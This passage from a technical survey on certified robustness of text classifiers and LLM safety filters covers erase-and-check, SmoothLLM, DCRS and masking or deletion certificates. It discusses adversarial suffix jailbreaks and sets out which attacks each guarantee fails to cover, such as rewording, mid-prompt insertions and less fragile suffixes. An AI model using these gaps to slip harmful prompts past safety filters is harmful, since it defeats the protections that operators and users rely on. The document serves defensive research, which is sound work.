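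The guarantee is also meant to cover suffix attacks, which add text to the end of a prompt. The masking theorem applies only when the length stays the same, so DCRS reserves space with dummy tokens. If a 200-token prompt is followed by 20 dummy tokens, a 20-token suffix replaces them. The input still has 220 tokens, and the attack counts as 20 substitutions.

This argument works only if the filter brings every prompt to the same length and the suffix fits into the reserved space. It doesn't cover an insertion in the middle of the prompt, which shifts the tokens after it. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* includes the fixed length in its threat model, so "arbitrary suffix" means any wording within the limit. To cover any wording, the certificate must also allow for the largest distance between a dummy token's vector and any other token's.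 The distance measure therefore helps most with small changes to existing words. DCRS also needs access to the embeddings, which a service that accepts only text doesn't provide.

Some safety filters read images as well as text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) presents a joint certificate for such filters that covers changes to the tokens and the image.

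### Erase-and-check

A safety filter is a classifier with two labels, harmful and harmless. Attackers, like spammers, want only one kind of mistake, a harmful request labeled harmless. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use this asymmetry in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* to obtain a certificate without a vote.

Erase-and-check removes tokens from the prompt in every way the certificate has to cover and runs a harmful-prompt filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags the full prompt or any of these versions, the method blocks the prompt. For example, if an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the method also blocks the attacked prompt, whatever text was added.

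The guarantee is deterministic if the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. One of the checked texts is the unaltered request, so certified accuracy on harmful requests is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. This avoids the trade-off in smoothing.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. For a 220-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the method needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end, 4,211 if they form one block anywhere, and more than $10^{28}$ if they can be scattered. Even three scattered tokens require about 1.8 million checks, so the guarantee is practical mainly for suffixes and single blocks.

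The certificate covers only insertions. If the attacker rewords the request or deletes part of it, none of the shortened versions will match the original request. The certificate also gives no guarantee for harmless prompts, and the filter is more likely to block them as the number of checks grows. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure is probably lower, because the shortened versions are very similar and the filter will tend to make the same decision on all of them.

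Cheng and colleagues call erase-and-check a heuristic and list no certificate for it. This is unfair, because its proof is simpler and sounder than theirs. In their tests, erase-and-check reduced GCG's success rate to 12.4%, but it lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 96.5% to 88.5% and took about five times as long as the undefended model.

### What SmoothLLM assumes about the attacker

Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreak suffixes. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and takes a vote on whether the resulting answers are harmful. It relies on the observation that automatically generated suffixes tend to stop working after a few changes.

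Its original guarantee turns this observation into an assumption, namely that a suffix fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. The chance that a copy defeats the attack is then the chance that the random noise changes $k$ or more characters of the suffix. For a 100-character suffix in which each character changes with a probability of 10%, the chances are:

| Changes needed to break the suffix | Chance that one copy breaks it |
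|---|---|
| 5 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 54.9% |
| 15 | 7.3% |

With many copies, the majority almost certainly defeats the attack when this chance is well above 50%, and almost certainly fails when it is well below. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on $k$. A probabilistic version of the assumption allows a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a suffix still works after $k$ changes. This is more realistic, because attacks on language models don't stop working at an exact number of changes, but the defender still has to estimate both $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from known attacks.

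SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only suffixes that are as fragile as the ones the defender measured, whereas the certificates for masking and deletion cover every text in the perturbation set. The guarantee may be a reasonable estimate of protection against existing attacks, but it would not apply to a new attack that produces less fragile suffixes, because those would violate the theorem's assumption.

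The same kind of random noise can support a certificate without any assumption about the suffix. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives lower bounds for random masking, random token replacement and random character changes from the general smoothing argument. Given the share of copies that the filter flags, it finds the worst possible arrangement of those votes by solving a knapsack problem like the one in AdaptDel. The prompt is certified if the share of flagged copies stays above the filter's threshold in that worst case.

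If the filter always gives the same yes-or-no answer for a given copy, a second version of the calculation can tighten the bound by excluding cases where the filter flags a copy only some of the time. An online model that sometimes answers the same text differently wouldn't meet this condition, so the defender would have to use the looser version.

### The largest certified models

The largest model with a published certificate appears to be GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 without disclosing its size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* used it as a safety filter on AdvBench, with noise that replaces random tokens with others from the vocabulary. The average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions. The paper also certified a filter using Llama-3-8B, whose weights are public, against an average of 6.41 substitutions, but only within a padded region reserved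 for a suffix. The two radii aren't comparable, because the GPT-4o certificate covers substitutions anywhere in the prompt.

The radii reported for GPT-3.5 under CluCERT and for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B under CSS are larger, but the proofs don't support them. Alpaca is the largest model certified in the self-denoising papers, which tested the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna only for resistance to attacks.

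All the safety results also need a matching figure for harmless prompts. AdvBench contains only harmful instructions, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have perfect certified accuracy on it. For GPT-4o, the average radius is about two tokens, far short of a 20-token suffix. A developer who added more noise to increase the radius would have to check how many harmless prompts the filter then blocked.

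## Comparing, choosing and checking certificates

Whether a certified accuracy of 80% on film reviews is a strong result depends on which edits the certificate covers, which reviews the developers tested and whether the proof is sound.

### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

The following certified accuracies are all for IMDB reviews, with no limit on the number of synonym swaps.

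| Method | Who ran it | Swaps the attacker may make | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | Jia and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours per word, with a language-model filter | 74.2% |
| IBP with a CNN | Ye and colleagues | Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 79.74% |
| IBP with a CNN | Zhao and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours per word, no filter | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | Ye and colleagues | Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 87.35% |
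| SAFER with BERT | Zhao and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours per word, no filter | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | Zhao and colleagues | Up to eight neighbours per word, no filter | 76.45% |

When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER and CISS with the same synonym table, CISS was 7.2 points better. But in the headline figures of the SAFER and CISS papers, SAFER is 11 points better. SAFER's result differs by 18 points between the two papers, more than the gap between the methods in either comparison.

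Much of this variation probably comes from the synonym tables. Zhao and colleagues describe the table they took from Jia and colleagues as more complicated than SAFER's. They also enlarged the perturbation set by dropping the language-model filter. For a given model and set of reviews, a larger perturbation set can lower certified accuracy but not raise it. The IBP figure is 5.6 points lower than in the original paper, although some of that difference may come from a separate training run.

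The network also affects the score. SAFER scored 87.35% with BERT and 81.16% with a CNN in the same experiment. The 87.35% result therefore differs from the original 74.2% result for IBP in method, network, synonym table and test reviews.

The difference in test reviews is the smallest of these differences. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 reviews, and a figure of 74% from a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Ye and colleagues used 1,250 randomly selected reviews. The 5.5-point gap between their IBP results is too large to be chance. However, none of the five certified accuracies that Ye and colleagues report for IMDB is a multiple of 0.08%, as any share of 1,250 reviews must be. They may have averaged several runs.

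Even a comparison within one paper depends on how much effort went into the competing methods. Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 76.73% with plain IBP after careful tuning, so a weak IBP baseline elsewhere may reflect poor tuning. Some papers also use a different denominator. For example, WordDP's 97.2% excludes every text the method couldn't certify.

A limited comparison is possible when one perturbation set contains the other. CISS scored 76.45% without the language-model filter, so it would score at least that on the same reviews with the filter. CISS therefore probably does at least as well as the original IBP model when tested with the filter, as that model was, although a two-point lead could come from the choice of reviews. SAFER's 87.35% can't be compared with the other table in this way.

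### Counting the texts a certificate covers

Certificates for replaced words and certificates for edit distance are similarly hard to compare, because their radii measure different things. Huang and colleagues (2024) compare them by certified cardinality, the number of texts a certificate covers. Certified accuracy at a cardinality of $c$ is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least $c$ texts. On SatNews, CERT-ED covered up to $10^{10}$ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy.

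The count for RanMASK is exact. An exact count for edit distance would take too much computation, so the count there is a lower bound, typically about a tenth of the true number. The table shows the median radius in words and the median number of texts covered.

| Dataset | Masking or deletion rate | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 2 words, $10^{12.25}$ texts | 2 words, $10^{12.65}$ texts |
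| Spam emails | 90% | 6 words, $10^{37.49}$ texts | 6 words, $10^{38.66}$ texts |
| Spam emails | 95% | 11 words, $10^{67.06}$ texts | 10 words, $10^{67.04}$ texts |
| SatNews | 95% | 7 words, $10^{47.09}$ texts | 8 words, $10^{54.76}$ texts |

For a 385-word article and a vocabulary of 50,265 words, raising the limit from seven replaced words to eight multiplies the number of texts by 2.4 million. A factor of $10^{10}$ therefore amounts to less than two additional edits.

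Allowing insertions and deletions, by contrast, hardly affects the number of texts covered. In the first two rows, where the radii are equal, CERT-ED covers only 2.5 and 15 times as many texts as RanMASK, even though RanMASK's certificate no longer holds once a single word is inserted. In the third row, certificates for 11 replaced words and for 10 arbitrary edits cover almost the same number of texts, but a spam filter's owner who expects inserted words should clearly prefer the certificate for 10 edits.

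The count also gives every text equal weight, though most are nonsense. "A thin plot with carburettor acting" counts as much as "a thin plot with great acting". If every word had eight listed substitutes, only about one in 40 million of the texts with two replaced words would use listed substitutes for both.

The vocabulary size is partly a convention. Huang and colleagues (2024) chose 50,265 to match RoBERTa, but their attacker edits words separated by spaces, and such a word can be any string of characters, so the true number of covered texts is unlimited. A vocabulary ten times as large would multiply the count for eight replaced words by $10^8$ without any change to the classifier.

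The number of texts covered can be misleading when comparing certificates for different kinds of perturbation set. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ variants under the synonym table of Jia and colleagues, while CERT-ED's median certificate for IMDB at a deletion rate of 90% covers about $10^{14}$ texts. The synonym certificate covers more texts but doesn't protect against even one misspelling.

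Cardinality is useful for comparing similar certificates on the same texts and vocabulary. If the owner of a spam filter has a collection of real attacks, I expect the share of them that falls within the certified radius to be more informative.

### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Accuracy under attack is easier to compare across methods, because anyone can run the same attack on two classifiers. But the usual attacks search less effectively against smoothed classifiers, and how well they work depends on details that have little to do with robustness.

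The ranking of two defences can reverse depending on whether the classifier returns votes or averaged scores, because votes can hide the small changes that an attack follows. Zeng and colleagues attacked SAFER and RanMASK on AG News in both settings. Both defences used BERT, and RanMASK masked 90% of the words.

| Attack | SAFER, votes | RanMASK, votes | SAFER, averaged scores | RanMASK, averaged scores |
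|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 78.6% | 51.9% | 26.1% | 47.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 78.4% | 51.8% | 31.9% | 39.6% |

SAFER does much better in the vote columns and worse in the others, for all three attacks. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how lopsided SAFER's votes are. The entropy of the votes, which is 0 when all copies agree, averaged 0.006 for SAFER and 0.587 for RanMASK. An average of 0.006 could arise if about nine texts in ten received a unanimous vote from 100 copies and the rest had a single dissenting copy.

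The averaged scores give a better idea of how the classifier would fare against an attacker who changes several words at once or uses a search that needs only labels. The vote columns still have some meaning, because hiding the scores makes a deployed system harder to attack.

Time limits can distort the results even more. Huang and colleagues (2024) counted an attack as failed if it did not finish within ten minutes, and on SatNews every CLARE attack on either smoothed classifier timed out. The reported accuracies under attack, 93.2% for CERT-ED and 91.2% for RanMASK, are therefore the same as the clean accuracies. The paper marks CERT-ED as the better defence in that column, but these figures contain no information about robustness.

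Reporting timeouts as a range is safer. The lower end counts every timeout as a successful attack, and the upper end counts every timeout as a failed one. For CERT-ED on SatNews under CLARE, the range runs from 0% to 93.2%, which is too wide to show whether CERT-ED withstands the attack.

Within the same time limit, an attack can also make more queries against a faster classifier, which put CERT-ED at a disadvantage against RanMASK. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of queries against each defence and enough time to make them. Slow classifiers do hinder real attackers, but they may be willing to wait longer than ten minutes.

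The number of random copies also affects the attack results. To save time, both papers used 100 copies per prediction in their attacks, but 1,000 in the certification experiments. If the classifier would label 55% of all possible copies correctly, it will label fewer than half of a random 100 correctly about 13% of the time. With 1,000 copies, this almost never happens. An attack that tries thousands of alterations has thousands of chances to get an unlucky sample, so some of its successes would disappear on a second attempt, which makes smoothed classifiers look worse than they are.

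Transfer attacks, which reuse texts that fooled an undefended model, usually make defences look better than direct attacks do. CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News was 89.67% against transferred TextFooler attacks and 56.1% when TextFooler attacked it directly. Transfer tests can also be very small, because they include only texts on which the original attack succeeded. For BAE-I on spam, the percentages fit a sample of 47 emails, with RanMASK ahead of CERT-ED by one email. Huang and colleagues (2024) claim that CERT-ED is more robust in 38 of 50 comparisons, and they count this as one of the 50.

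### Restating the claim

When checking a certificate, it helps to first write out the perturbation set in one sentence, such as "No three insertions, deletions or replacements of space-separated words can change the label of an email." If the paper and code don't give enough information to write that sentence, the certified accuracy can't be interpreted. It also helps to have people label a few of the altered texts.

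Preprocessing can change what a certificate covers without anyone noticing. Suppose a program cuts every email to its first 300 words before smoothing. An attacker who inserts a word at the start also pushes out the 300th word, so the shortened email changes by two edits. A radius of 6 then covers only three such insertions. Shortening the random copies after the deletion step avoids the problem, because the shortening is then part of the base classifier.

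### Checking the theorem against the code

Adapting a method's code can easily break the conditions of its theorem. For example, SAFER's theorem requires a word and its synonyms to have sampling sets of equal size, and a developer might break this condition by removing a few unsuitable words from some of the sets.

Suppose the sampling set for "good" is "good" and "great", while the set for "great" also contains "fine" and "superb". If a review's "good" is replaced with "great", the formula gives an overlap of 1, because both words in the set for "good" are also in the set for "great". An overlap of 1 implies that the swap can't change any votes. But half of the copies of the altered review contain "fine" or "superb", and the base classifier could give all of them another label. The certificate would be false, and the output wouldn't show it. A simple test in the code can check for this by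 comparing the set sizes for every pair of synonyms.

CERT-ED's theorem requires the lower bound on the winning label's share and the upper bound on the runner-up's to hold jointly at the stated confidence, which is easy to overlook. If a program computes each bound separately at 95%, the chance that both hold may be as low as 90%. Computing each at 97.5% keeps that chance at 95% or higher.

Estimates that take the place of bounds are harder to find, because the program runs normally and the results look plausible. One way is to go through the certification formula and classify every number in it:

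| Method | Computed exactly | Bounded with a stated confidence | Only estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Overlap of the sampling sets | Lead in the vote | nothing |
| CISS | Interval bounds on the text's vector | Vote share | nothing |
| CERT-ED | Chance that a copy avoids the edits | Both vote shares | nothing |
| RanMASK | Chance that a changed word is visible | Vote share | $\beta$ |

Collecting more copies doesn't make RanMASK's estimate of $\beta$ a valid bound. If an attacker could influence a number in the last column, the resulting radius is an estimate of robustness, not a certificate.

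Readers should also compare a reported radius with the largest one the method allows. For masking and deletion with long texts and high masking or deletion rates, this limit is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of words each copy keeps, provided the classifier predicts the label with the most votes. The comparison takes only simple arithmetic, without the code or the model, and is enough to identify the impossible radii reported for RanMASK, MaskPure and CSS.

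### Error rates for one text and for a whole test set

The error rate $\alpha$ of a smoothing certificate applies to a single text. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.1%, Ye and colleagues to 1%, and both Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues (2024) to 5%. These rates also limit the error in the certified accuracy of a whole test set.

Suppose a share $t$ of the test texts truly qualifies for a correct certificate. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the others can be expected to get one by bad luck, so the reported certified accuracy $C$ is on average no more than $t + \alpha(1-t)$. Rearranging gives

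$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At an error rate of 1%, the true figure for SAFER's reported 87.35% could be as low as 87.22%, a negligible difference. At an error rate of 5%, a reported 50% could be as low as 47.4%, and a reported 10% as low as 5.3%. The correction therefore matters most at large radii, where few texts have certificates. It is a worst case, because a text whose vote falls far short of the threshold has almost no chance of a false certificate. The choice of test texts adds a separate sampling error.

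Some uses require every certificate on a list to be valid. With 1,000 texts, dividing a 5% error rate by 1,000 keeps the chance of even one false certificate to at most 5%. The stricter rate weakens the certificates surprisingly little. If 95% of 4,000 copies agree, the lower Clopper-Pearson bound on the vote share is 0.944 at an error rate of 5% and about 0.935 at 0.005%. With two labels and a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED certifies five edits in either case. I see little reason not to use the stricter rate, unless many votes are close to the threshold.

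The error rate applies only if the program certifies each text once. If the program draws new copies whenever certification fails and keeps the first success, the probability of a false certificate can reach 64% after 20 attempts at a 5% error rate. A paper is unlikely to describe such a loop, so checking for it means reading the code.

### Attacking inside the certified set

The last check is to attack certified texts using only edits that their certificates cover. An attack's default settings are usually wrong for this, since they may allow words outside the synonym table. The attack needs the same table, tokenizer and limit on edits as the certificate, and it should use averaged scores to guide its search.

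Zhao and colleagues ran the ASCC attack on CISS with the same table the certificate uses, partly as a sanity check on their certification procedure. Accuracy under attack was slightly above certified accuracy, as it should be. But comparing the two totals is only a weak check, because a false certificate on one text can go unnoticed if the attack fails on several texts without certificates. It is better to check the certified texts one by one.

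For a deterministic certificate, a single successful attack on a certified text proves that the theorem or the code contains an error. With smoothing, the tester should first repeat the vote on the altered text with many fresh copies, perhaps 10,000, to confirm that the label has changed. If it has, certifying the original text again with more copies can often show whether the false certificate came from an unlucky draw or a faulty method. If 1,000 texts were tested at an error rate of 5%, unlucky draws would produce at most 50 false certificates on average.

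Ordinary attacks may still fail to reveal a faulty proof, because real classifiers rarely behave as badly as the theorem allows. A tester can replace the model with a tiny, deliberately fragile classifier, such as one that labels a copy "positive" whenever the word "superb" is visible. On a ten-word text, a program can calculate the vote shares exactly and try every set of changed positions. The certifier should never issue a certificate that this search contradicts. For SAFER, a tester can construct the worst possible classifier by following the proof of the tightness theorem. These tests take seconds and would have exposed the problem with $\beta$ in RanMASK.

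Attacks on real models take far more computation. Huang and colleagues (2024) estimate that their attack experiments used 200 days of A100 time, while certification took 250 hours. Someone with limited computing time should therefore start with the artificial classifiers and then attack a few hundred certified texts.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on which edits the attacker can make and whether the developer can retrain the classifier. If several methods suit a task, the only reliable way to rank them is to run them on the same texts from that task, with the same perturbation set and error rate. The computing requirements below were measured on different hardware, so they indicate only rough scale.

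| Task and edits | Access needed | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two typos or listed swaps in a short text | Labels only, if the classifier is deterministic | Check every variant | Up to about 21,000 runs for two typos in a sentence | Impossible for more than a few edits |
| Synonym swaps, where a small network is accurate enough | Weights and full training | IBP training with learned word vectors | Two to four times the usual training time; seconds to certify 1,000 reviews | Lower clean accuracy |
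| Synonym swaps with a pretrained model and a sparse synonym table | Labels, and preferably fine-tuning | SAFER | About 5,000 runs per text | Fails when the table links many words |
| Synonym swaps with a pretrained model and a dense synonym table | Weights and full training | CISS | About 30,000 noisy copies per text | The model sees the text only through a shallow encoder |
| Any replacement of a few words, in short texts about a clear topic | Labels and fine-tuning | RanMASK with $\beta = 1$ | 13 seconds per film review on an A100 | One inserted or deleted word voids the certificate |
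| Insertions, deletions and replacements in long texts, such as spam | Labels and fine-tuning | CERT-ED | 3 seconds per film review on an A100 | Small radii for sentiment and for short texts |
| Harmful prompts with added text | Labels from a deterministic safety filter | Erase-and-check | 21 runs for a suffix of up to 20 tokens; 4,211 for a block anywhere in a 220-token prompt | Covers only insertions and may block more harmless prompts |
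| A few arbitrary edits, with a large model behind a text-only service | Text answers only | Random deletion without fine-tuning | Up to several thousand calls per text | The model has to classify texts with most of their words missing |
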